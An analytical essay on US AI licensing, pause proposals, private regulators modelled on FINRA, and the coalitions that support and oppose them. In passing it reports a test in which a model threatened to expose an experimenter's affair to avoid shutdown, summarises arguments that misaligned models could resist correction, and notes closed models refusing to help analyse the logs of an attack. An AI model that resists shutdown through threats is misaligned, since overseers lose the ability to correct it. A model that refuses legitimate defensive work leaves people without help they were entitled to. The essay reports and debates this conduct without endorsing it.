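Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. The Advocates' *Freedom First*, a libertarian statement of the constitutional case, assumes they are, but accepts that the First Amendment allows some AI regulation. After a mother sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her son, who had used its chatbots, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive, but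 Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that would still be true if the platform left the choices to an AI.

The better argument for protecting a chatbot's answers rests on the rights of the people who read them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail and did not need to decide whether foreign propagandists had any. A chatbot's users could make the same claim even if the chatbot has no rights.

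### Which parts of a licensing law are most exposed

| What the law requires | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval that depends on the facts or opinions in a model's answers | Very high | Officials judge content before the public sees it |
| Permission to publish research or source code | High | People use both to explain ideas, as Bernstein did |
| Permission to release an open-weight model | Unclear | Publishing resembles speech, but the parameters work more like a machine |
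| Published safety reports | Moderate | Companies have some right not to speak, though courts accept many factual disclosures |
| Approval to sell access, based on tests for dangerous abilities | Fairly low | Officials judge what the model can do |
| Limits on training or on building data centres | Low | These mostly regulate conduct |

Stricter rules on AI are not always more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A halt to data-centre construction would stop far more AI development than a requirement to report on AI models, but it may be easier to defend in court. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A court would be more likely to accept a requirement to report whether a model can help to make a pathogen, because that subject is less political.

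If the department refused Acme a charter because testers got working instructions for a biological weapon out of its finished model, Acme could argue that the refusal was a prior restraint, but the government's interest would be about as strong as it could ever be. If the department refused because the model gave "misleading" answers about immigration, Acme would very probably win. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls between these cases. Its ban on deploying untested systems, in the text on congress.wiki, presumably covers posting an open-weight model online. But the bill requires developers to take part in the tests, which gives officials less room to act as censors than a charter requirement does.

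A company that expects officials to judge its model may also censor the model. RealClearWire (2026) made this point against the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots. Developers can't predict exactly what a model will write, so they would have to filter out more than the law forbids to be sure of obeying it. The effect would be stronger under a licence, because the company could lose the product rather than just pay a fine.

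### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

Several people in the industry and the Trump administration have looked for a regulator that is not a government agency. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American brokerage firms. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the two sides could soon agree on the idea.

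Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas who also writes for the Cato Institute, welcomed the idea of a FINRA for AI, with reservations. In a paper's abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepted that the government knows less than the companies and moves too slowly, and called this a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority. But he wanted limits on the project, and in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (September 2026) he thought new rules should address clear market failures, or cases where uncertainty about regulation prevents important development.

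Frazier (2026) had explained the constitutional difficulty a month earlier in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. He says Congress can't give a private body coercive power and leave it unsupervised. The body must stay subordinate to public officials, and the more power it has over unwilling companies, the more closely officials must supervise it. But close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that a private regulator was supposed to avoid.

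In the 1930s the Securities and Exchange Commission left most regulation of the securities industry to the stock exchanges. Its chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the commission much more power over private regulators' rules and punishments.

Courts are still working out the limits on private regulators' power. FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities in 2022, later decided that the firm had disobeyed its order, and began a fast-track process to expel it. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case, because an expelled broker can hardly stay in business. An AI company that lost a compulsory safety certificate would be in the same position.

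The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) makes the more basic objection that FINRA's officials wield real executive power but were not appointed in the way the Constitution requires. Not all lawyers agree that such bodies have a constitutional problem. *Between Contract and Command* (2026), a law review article, argues that critics often treat FINRA as a public agency and overlook the contracts with its members on which its authority rests. A 2024 post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued that the Constitution contains no special rule against delegating power to private parties.

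The contract argument is persuasive only while membership is voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which defends the idea, calls compulsion the "constitutional hinge". It notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept final authority. The Constitution therefore probably allows a private AI body to test models and advise an agency, but probably not to block a release on its own authority.

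Frazier would have several private bodies test for particular dangers, each under an agency that already has expertise in the field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a company or suspend a release, or at least review it promptly before it took effect. Congress would set the deadlines. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele 2026), written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, likewise gives private regulators only a narrow role.

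This plan deals with delegation fairly well, but it is less clear who would supervise tests for loss of human control, since no existing agency has regulated anything like it. The plan also doesn't resolve the speech question, because the government could still block publications, even if it did so on expert advice.

### What enforcement would require

A licence to sell access to a model is easy to enforce, since the company has to advertise its product. Limits on training are much harder to enforce, because anyone with enough chips can train a model in private. To enforce them, the government would need to know who owns the chips, who rents them and, at least roughly, what they are computing.

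Critics have good reason to expect this monitoring to spread. A training run at the Sanders-Casar threshold now requires about 3,200 H100 chips running for three months. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halved every 15 months, 200 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after five years. After ten years, a dozen chips would be enough, and they would fit in two servers. A government that wanted to keep that ability out of private hands would then have to monitor university departments and small offices as well as giant data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty already sets its monitoring threshold at 16 chips.

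Financial surveillance similarly grew without anyone voting to expand it. Since the early 1970s American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The government never raised the figure for inflation, so the rule now applies to sums that would have been worth less than $1,500 when it began. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their banks keep. The government could argue the same about a data centre's records, although the Court has since protected some sensitive data, such as mobile phone locations.

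Open-weight models raise the problem sooner because people already run them. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) accuses foreign policy hawks and safety activists of wanting to stop companies from running such models on their own computers. Enforcing a ban on using models already released would require a great deal of surveillance, unlike a ban on new releases, which requires little.

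Reason's *Intel Is Reportedly the Latest Company Trump Wants a Piece Of* mentions that American authorities already track shipments of advanced chips in secret to stop buyers from diverting them to China. The surveillance argument applies mainly to permanent bans, because a pause of a year or two would end before its threshold reached small users.

Some supporters of a permanent ban have tried to answer the civil liberties objection. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* proposes prohibiting superintelligence but treating computing power differently, because chips have so many other uses. In principle, this would leave ordinary users alone. But the government would still have to find anyone secretly building superintelligence, and chips are the easiest part of that work to detect.

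### Would officials favour their friends?

Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman combine these fears in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They describe the bill as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech, citing its prison terms, its pause of uncertain length and a department that would monitor and control AI. They also argue that the bill would shrink the profits of large AI companies, which contradicts Sanders's proposal that the public own half of those companies and that a public fund share out the profits. They suggest that the real aim may be control.

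The point about the length of the pause is fair. The supposed contradiction is less convincing, since a politician can consistently want slower growth in an industry and more public ownership of it. Calling the government's control "comprehensive" also goes too far, because the pause would cover only models above the compute threshold. The main provisions do not dictate the content of a model's output. The danger to speech comes from the department's discretion over approvals, which a hostile official could use for other purposes.

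Thierer had given examples of this in June in an R Street Institute essay, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. The essay argues against public ownership of AI companies, an option that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill also raises, as Reason (2025) noticed. But his best example involves broadcasters' licences, which Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' jokes about President Trump.

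Regulators with no responsibility for speech can still use their powers to punish it. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such pressure would violate the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism.

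Courts can therefore stop some of these abuses, but a company that will need another approval in six months may prefer not to sue. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". An administration with different politics could write a different standard, and a licensing authority could apply it to models sold to any customer, not just the government.

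But none of these officials needed an AI licensing law. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's existing power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected expression. If so, a narrow statute with published criteria, deadlines and quick court review might leave companies freer than they were in June 2026, when the White House restricted Anthropic's models under export rules. Congress would also have to restrict those older powers, or officials could keep using them whenever the new law was inconvenient.

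### "Right to compute" laws

Opponents have also tried to write protections into law before any licensing system exists. Thierer told Reason (2026) that the data-centre moratorium was a "declaration of war on computation". Koopman and Frazier objected in *The problem with pausing data centers* that limiting computing power "rations progress through politics". A right to compute would make that objection a legal test for such limits.

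Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. It requires any state or local restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, but it applies to computing in general, so nobody has to prove that a model is speech. The law counts preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres among the compelling interests. It also requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

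The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that drafts bills for states to copy, has a model act with nearly the same test. Legislators in Ohio introduced a version, and some in New Hampshire proposed adding the right to the state constitution.

These laws would be most effective against broad local rules. A Montana county that banned all data centres because residents disliked AI would probably lose in court. A state licence limited to models shown to be capable of helping build a biological weapon might survive, since preventing mass death is a compelling interest and the rule would be narrow. A licence for every model above a compute threshold would be harder to justify, because many of those models would be harmless.

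These state laws would not constrain Congress, since a federal pause would override them. A later legislature can also repeal an ordinary statute or add an exception to it. A state could even argue that once it has outlawed unlicensed training, such training no longer falls under the "lawful purposes" that the law protects. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the right almost worthless, but the drafters could have ruled it out explicitly.

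### Other dangerous work already needs a licence

Supporters of licensing reply that free societies already require permission for dangerous activities. Pilots, explosives makers and nuclear plant operators all need licences, and few people consider this censorship. The comparison works well for an AI system that breaks into computers or runs a laboratory, but less well for one that mostly answers questions, because an explosives licence doesn't affect what anyone can read.

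Supporters of licensing can also argue that the proposed thresholds would exempt nearly everyone. A novelist using a chatbot, for example, would need no permit. This is a good answer to the fear that every programmer would need a licence. But thousands of people may depend on one licensed model, so a decision about a single company can affect what they all read.

A narrow threshold can also create a constitutional problem. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 each year, so only a few large publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1983, partly because a government that can single out a few publishers can punish them. AI companies might cite the case against a rule that covers only the largest developers. Their argument would be harder to win than the newspapers' was, because Minnesota's only aim was revenue, while a licensing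 law would have a safety reason for focusing on the most capable models.

A final reply is that leaving AI alone may not protect liberty either. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that face-recognition networks, automatic removal of social media posts and crime-prediction software already strengthen authoritarian governments. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) is more sceptical, arguing that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. A far more capable system might not share those weaknesses, and a company or government that controlled it alone could need much less cooperation from soldiers, police and civil servants.

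Licensing would reduce this danger only if it also applied to the government. If a law stopped private companies from building the most capable models but exempted the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the state would have abilities that nobody outside it could match or examine.

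## Who opposes pauses and licences, and what divides them?

Groups that want very different things have all argued against AI pauses or licences since 2023. Libertarians oppose licensing partly because they fear a state with abilities that nobody outside it can match. The Trump administration also opposes licensing, but it wants the American state to have the best AI in the world. Chip makers dislike restrictions that would lose them customers, and some researchers think a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

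### Three levels of belief

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain how alliances like this form and why they last. An advocacy coalition is a set of groups and officials who share important beliefs about a policy and coordinate to some degree over years. Sabatier sorted these beliefs into three levels. Core beliefs concern basic values, such as whether liberty matters more than security, and he compared changing them to a religious conversion. Policy beliefs apply those values to one field, for example in judging how serious a problem is and whether markets or governments should deal with it. Tactical positions, which Sabatier called secondary aspects, concern details such as the wording of a bill, and people give them up most easily.

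| Bloc | Core belief | Belief about AI policy | Position on a federal AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market institutes | Individual liberty and distrust of officials | Courts and existing laws should deal with harm once it appears | Many want a light one |
| Accelerationists | Technological growth is good in itself | Faster development is usually better | Hostile to anything that slows development |
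| Open-model companies and their investors | None in common | Wide access to models improves competition and security | Want protection for open models |
| Trade associations | None in common | Rules should be uniform and cheap to follow | Mostly want one that overrides state laws |
| Trump administration | American power | Rules must not cost the country its lead over China | Wants to override state laws, but officials disagree about a new regulator |

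The framework fits this opposition only loosely. Sabatier meant it for coalitions that last a decade or more, but many of these groups have worked on AI for only a few years. Companies also fit it awkwardly, because a company can change sides when its business changes.

### The free-market institutes

A handful of non-profits produce most of the arguments about trial and error, regulatory capture and free speech. The Cato Institute is the most consistently libertarian of them and attacks both Republican and Democratic governments. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, is more willing to bargain. Its founders left the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, in 2012 after it put up a billboard comparing people who worried about global warming to the Unabomber.

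The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, published Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014. Its faculty director, the economist Tyler Cowen, argued in March 2023 that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, so people should distrust confident predictions of doom and paradise equally. The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against regulation in many industries and often takes agencies to court. Americans for Prosperity does less research and more organising, and its lobbyists and volunteers press legislators in Washington and the states.

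The Abundance Institute, founded in Utah in 2024, promotes new technologies and is the most optimistic of the group. Chris Koopman, its chief executive, and Kevin Frazier, who is also a senior fellow there, argue that people must understand a technology before they can design institutions for it, and that they come to understand it by building and using it. Koopman and Frazier (2026) add that those who predicted catastrophe have been "wrong six times over". Repeated failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the people who made them, but they are weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could.

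The institutes also dispute the evidence of danger. In 2025 Amodei described a test in which an Anthropic model threatened to tell an experimenter's wife about his adultery unless he dropped a plan to shut it down. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology fellow at Cato, told Reason that the test was "very contrived". This criticism was fair because a staged test can't show how often a model would behave like this in ordinary use. The same criticism does not apply to the break-ins of summer 2026, because the testers did not intend their models to attack real companies.

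American charities do not have to name their donors publicly, so the record of who funds this work is incomplete. The industrialist Charles Koch helped found Cato in the 1970s, and he and his brother David founded Americans for Prosperity in 2004. Koch foundations have also given millions of dollars to George Mason University. This money helped the institutes grow, but it is poor evidence of why their staff oppose AI licensing, since Thierer made the same case about the internet long before chatbots existed. Donors also don't always get their way. In 2012 the Koch brothers sued over control of Cato, and the settlement left it with a board that chooses its own members.

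Sabatier and two colleagues found in the 1980s that people in a policy fight tend to overestimate their opponents' power and malice, a tendency they called the "devil shift". Both sides of the AI debate are prone to it. Critics of the institutes point to Koch, while critics of the safety movement point to its own wealthy donors.

### Investors and accelerationists

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, is the most prominent investor in the opposition. It gave money to Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the group had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its other donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder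 Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. All of these donors could profit from lighter rules, but they may also believe what they say, as Andreessen's writing suggests he does.

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which named the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The manifesto drew on effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and started a chip company. Drawing on thermodynamics, Verdon and his co-founders argued that the universe favours systems that capture and use more and more energy, that life and markets are such systems, and that people should help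 this process by building greater intelligence as fast as possible.

Even if physics does favour such systems, that does not mean people ought to help them. The movement's core belief also differs from Cato's. Libertarians want people to be free to choose, even if they choose to develop technology slowly. Accelerationists value growth itself, so they could welcome a huge government programme to build AI that libertarians would oppose.

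Accelerationists also disagree among themselves. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of accelerationism that would speed up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, though he preferred to try liability rules first. Few free-market thinkers would accept such a cut.

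### The open-model letter

The opposition gained its largest group of corporate allies through Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July about open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, many start-ups and the non-profit Linux Foundation.

They had pressing reasons to write. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune reported that the release had led policymakers in Washington to raise a possible crackdown on Chinese AI. The administration was also working on a safety-testing framework due on 1 August, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Rules written in a hurry to stop Chinese models might also have restricted American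 ones.

The signatories argue that open models let a business or university adapt advanced AI without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede a developer loses control of the parameters after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a standard close to Thierer's test for regulation.

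The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about defenders. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so the company used open models that it could run itself. A closed developer could fix this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face needed help at once. The argument is much weaker for biology, because nobody can repair the human immune system within days of finding a flaw, as a company can with its software.

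In *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington DC*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) treated the letter as a plea for free competition. That is partly right, but the signatories also ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools, both of which a strict libertarian would oppose.

### Open companies against closed ones

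Axios explained the companies' positions mainly by how they make money. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever another model creates demand for them. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members included SpaceXAI and more than 25 other companies, to press for regulatory support for open models. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones could force it to lower its prices.

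Profit does not fully explain who signed the letter, because Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and both signed within days. Signing may have committed them to little, since the letter opposes "premature" restrictions without defining when a restriction would stop being premature.

Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei's objections concern authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The letter's signatories call distillation widely used and legitimate, and want the law to deal only with unlawful ways of copying closed models. The dispute is as much about business as safety, because cheap copying helps competitors catch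 up and reduces what the leader can earn from a model that was expensive to train.

OpenAI is hard to place in a single coalition. It signed the open-model letter, and its chief scientist signed the employees' petition, released a few days later, for a way to slow AI development. Its president funds Leading the Future.

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, signed the letter with a qualification. Block (2026) wrote that openness can strengthen security "when paired with adequate investment in auditing and maintenance". This position is compatible with independent testing, which many supporters of regulation also want. But Block opposes premature restrictions, so it would probably resist any rule that forbade a release before an audit was complete.

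### Trade associations

Trade associations represent companies with different interests, so they tend to ask for uniform rules, low costs and few lawsuits, which most members can accept. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest, spent more than $70 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though this covered all its issues, including taxes and trade. NetChoice, which represents large internet companies, has often sued states over technology laws.

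Some newer groups focus on technology policy. The American Edge Project argues that conflicting state laws would slow the United States in its race with China. The American Innovators Network, which signed the open-model letter, mainly represents start-ups. In 2025 it lobbied senators by email, phone and text to support a block on state AI laws.

The associations and the institutes sometimes work together. Thierer, Orrell and Meserole, who replied to the pause letter in 2023, had just served on an AI commission set up by the Chamber, according to the R Street Institute. The commission's report recommended risk-based rules for AI, and the Chamber publicly called for them. A business lobby has less reason than a libertarian to dislike regulation as such, because clear rules can reduce its members' legal risk.

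### The Trump administration

Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration opposes licensing because it wants American companies to win, so it has less reason than Cato to limit its own power over those companies.

The executive order of June 2026 was an attempt to review models without licensing them. Under the order, the government asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The order also forbids mandatory licensing. Yet the White House restricted Anthropic's models that month, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

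Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, attacked such delays on commercial grounds. He argued, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, that developers recover much of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts five months, a 30-day delay uses up a fifth of it. The loss is smaller if every American company faces the same delay, because competing American models will also be late, but Chinese companies would still have an extra month to catch up.

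Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, objected to the lack of legal limits on the government's controls. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have the controls lifted, the government gave only verbal evidence for them, and the public learned the reasons from the press. He wanted Congress to pass a law that covered only significant risks and let companies challenge decisions. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank that often disagrees with Cato, also wants disclosure, court review and a congressional override whenever the government tries to restrict a model. Libertarians and progressives can agree on this because both expect to be out of power some of the time.

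Officials also disagree with each other. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Republican senator Dave McCormick and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis all favour a private regulator modelled on FINRA. Sacks, who no longer speaks for the White House, opposes a new agency. In September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed an accord on frontier model safety with AI executives on the 29th. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The administration seems more willing to make deals with companies than to accept a law that would bind both.

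### No rules, or one set of rules?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) describes the libertarian position as one in which the government only enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Held strictly, that position would require nothing new from Congress, but most opponents of pauses and licences now want Congress to act. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly because he feared that state laws would otherwise set national policy. Leading the Future also wants a national framework.

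The free-market case for a single framework is mainly about fixed costs. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) notes that more than 20 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, and argues that the differences between them hurt small companies most. It also criticises a proposed federal AI framework for lacking a privacy standard, which means it favours a new federal regulation as a way to have fewer regulations overall.

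These groups all call for a federal law, but they want it to do different things. Thierer mainly wants it to restrain the states, while Londoño wants it to restrain the White House. Trade associations mainly want one set of rules, and might accept fairly demanding ones if every competitor had to follow them. A bill that did only one of these things could easily split the groups.

### Federalism against preemption

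Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, forces American conservatives to choose between light regulation and state autonomy. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed requiring states to stop regulating AI for ten years to get a share of a $500 million fund. The Texas Tribune named Senators Rand Paul, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson among the plan's most ardent Republican opponents.

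Paul and Hawley are unlikely allies. Hawley wants strict AI rules, while Paul, the Senate's best-known libertarian, votes against most regulation. But a senator can think a state's AI law is foolish and still think Washington shouldn't forbid it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called Cruz's plan "federal overreach" because it threatened a law the governor had just signed.

Supporters of preemption have a good reply for rules about the models themselves. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may set policy for the whole country. A Texan who dislikes California's rules cannot vote against the legislators who wrote them. The reply is weaker for laws about how people use AI, because a state can forbid sexual deepfakes of children or biased hiring software without changing what anyone may do elsewhere.

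Free-market principles can also support letting states regulate AI. If nobody knows the best way to do it, fifty legislatures can try different approaches and copy whatever works, much as Wildavsky wanted industries to do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues instead that premature and inconsistent laws would raise costs and keep competitors out. It describes a halt to new state AI laws as a "strategic pause". This is more consistent with opposing a pause on AI than it may sound, because both positions put the burden of proof on the regulator. But Congress might block state laws and then never agree on anything to replace them.

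American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* denies that companies want to avoid regulation, arguing that states could still pass laws "facilitating AI development and deployment". This hardly answers the charge, because a law that helps companies does not regulate them.

Republican states have continued to act regardless. By September 2026 Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If it succeeded, a conservative state would have imposed stricter limits than most bills before Congress proposed.

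### Critics who want more regulation, or more safety

Some of the earliest critics of the 2023 pause letter wanted companies to face tougher rules. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a paper on the dangers of language models, which the letter cited. They replied within days that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted laws that made companies document their training data and tell people when they were looking at AI-generated material.

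In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms. The 10,800 participants were in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public. Legislators are different because their time is limited, and hearings on superintelligence leave less of it for hearings on hiring software.

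The two kinds of concern can lead to the same policies. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed that people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which they support a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. It suggested starting with military AI, the protection of public debate and standards for AI research. Today, a duty to report incidents would suit both groups, but a pause on frontier training would not, because it would leave every existing model in use and the harm that Gebru and her colleagues described would continue.

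Others oppose a pause because they fear catastrophe. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that safety research needs capable models to study. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes a political argument to the same audience, that the present enthusiasm for a pause will not last and that the versions governments are most likely to enact would set safety back badly. The data-centre moratorium partly supports him, because it would delay construction without limiting what companies could train in existing centres. His objection would be much weaker against a pause that targeted dangerous training directly and ended on a fixed date.

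## Who supports pauses and licences, and what divides them?

The best-known campaigns for a pause want a halt that lasts until someone can show that more powerful AI is safe, which could take decades. The wider movement for stricter rules also includes unions, bereaved parents, conservative broadcasters, lobbyists for incident reporting and more than a thousand employees of the AI companies. All these groups think governments should do more about AI, but they often disagree about what, and several regard the companies as the enemy.

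| Bloc | Main worry | What it wants | Attitude to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for a halt or ban | Extinction or loss of control | No superintelligence without strong evidence of safety | Do not trust them to stop |
| Safety-law groups | Catastrophe, and some present harms | Incident reports, testing, liability | Will work with them on a law |
| Unions | Jobs, pay and monitoring at work | Contract terms and human operators | Bargain with employers that use AI |
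| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm children | Age limits and the right to sue | Mostly opponents, sometimes partners |
| Digital-rights groups | Surveillance and corporate power | Strict rules that spare open models | Hostile |
| Populist conservatives | Lost jobs and unaccountable billionaires | Limits on superintelligence, strong state laws | Hostile |
| AI companies and their staff | Losing control of AI in a race | Common tests and a way to slow down together | Trust their own more than its rivals |

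### Campaigns for a halt or a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, makes the most radical case. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, hoping to build a superintelligence himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not write a model's goals. They train it until it behaves well, and it may end up with goals they never intended.
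2. A mismatch that does little harm in a weak model could be fatal in one that outthinks people, because that model could resist correction.
3. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right at the first attempt, and nobody knows how.
4. Until somebody does, governments should stop everyone from trying.

There is good evidence for the first step, including Anthropic's finding that some of its own models were misaligned. The third is more doubtful because it assumes that lessons from models people can still correct will not carry over to models they can't. Developers who improve their models gradually might learn enough along the way. But the conclusion does not depend on the near-certainty of the book's title, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could still want a halt.

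Other campaigns focus on persuading the public and legislators. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and its volunteers protest outside AI companies' offices and write to politicians. ControlAI, which began in London, briefs legislators one at a time. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

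### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, released a much shorter statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained as AI vastly more capable than humans. They said the ban should stay until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

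Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of a later Future of Life Institute newsletter. They included eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon.

The new ban would last indefinitely, unlike the pause proposed in 2023, but it would cover much less. Acme, the hypothetical developer, could release its finished model and train the successor unless the successor was likely to be superintelligent. The signatories did not explain how anyone would know that in advance, or who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. Their second condition partly addresses Haggstrom's complaint that nobody has asked the world's population to accept the risk.

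The institute published a poll with the statement. According to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, about 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable, and 5 per cent favoured rapid, unregulated development. The poll is decent evidence that the public is uneasy, but weaker evidence that it supports a ban, because people can want proof of safety without having decided how much medical progress, or how much of the lead over China, they would give up to get it.

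Bannon and Rice could both sign the statement because it was so short. They share a position on one technology but few of the core beliefs that Sabatier thought held coalitions together, so they might well disagree over a bill that named a regulator.

### Groups that want narrower laws

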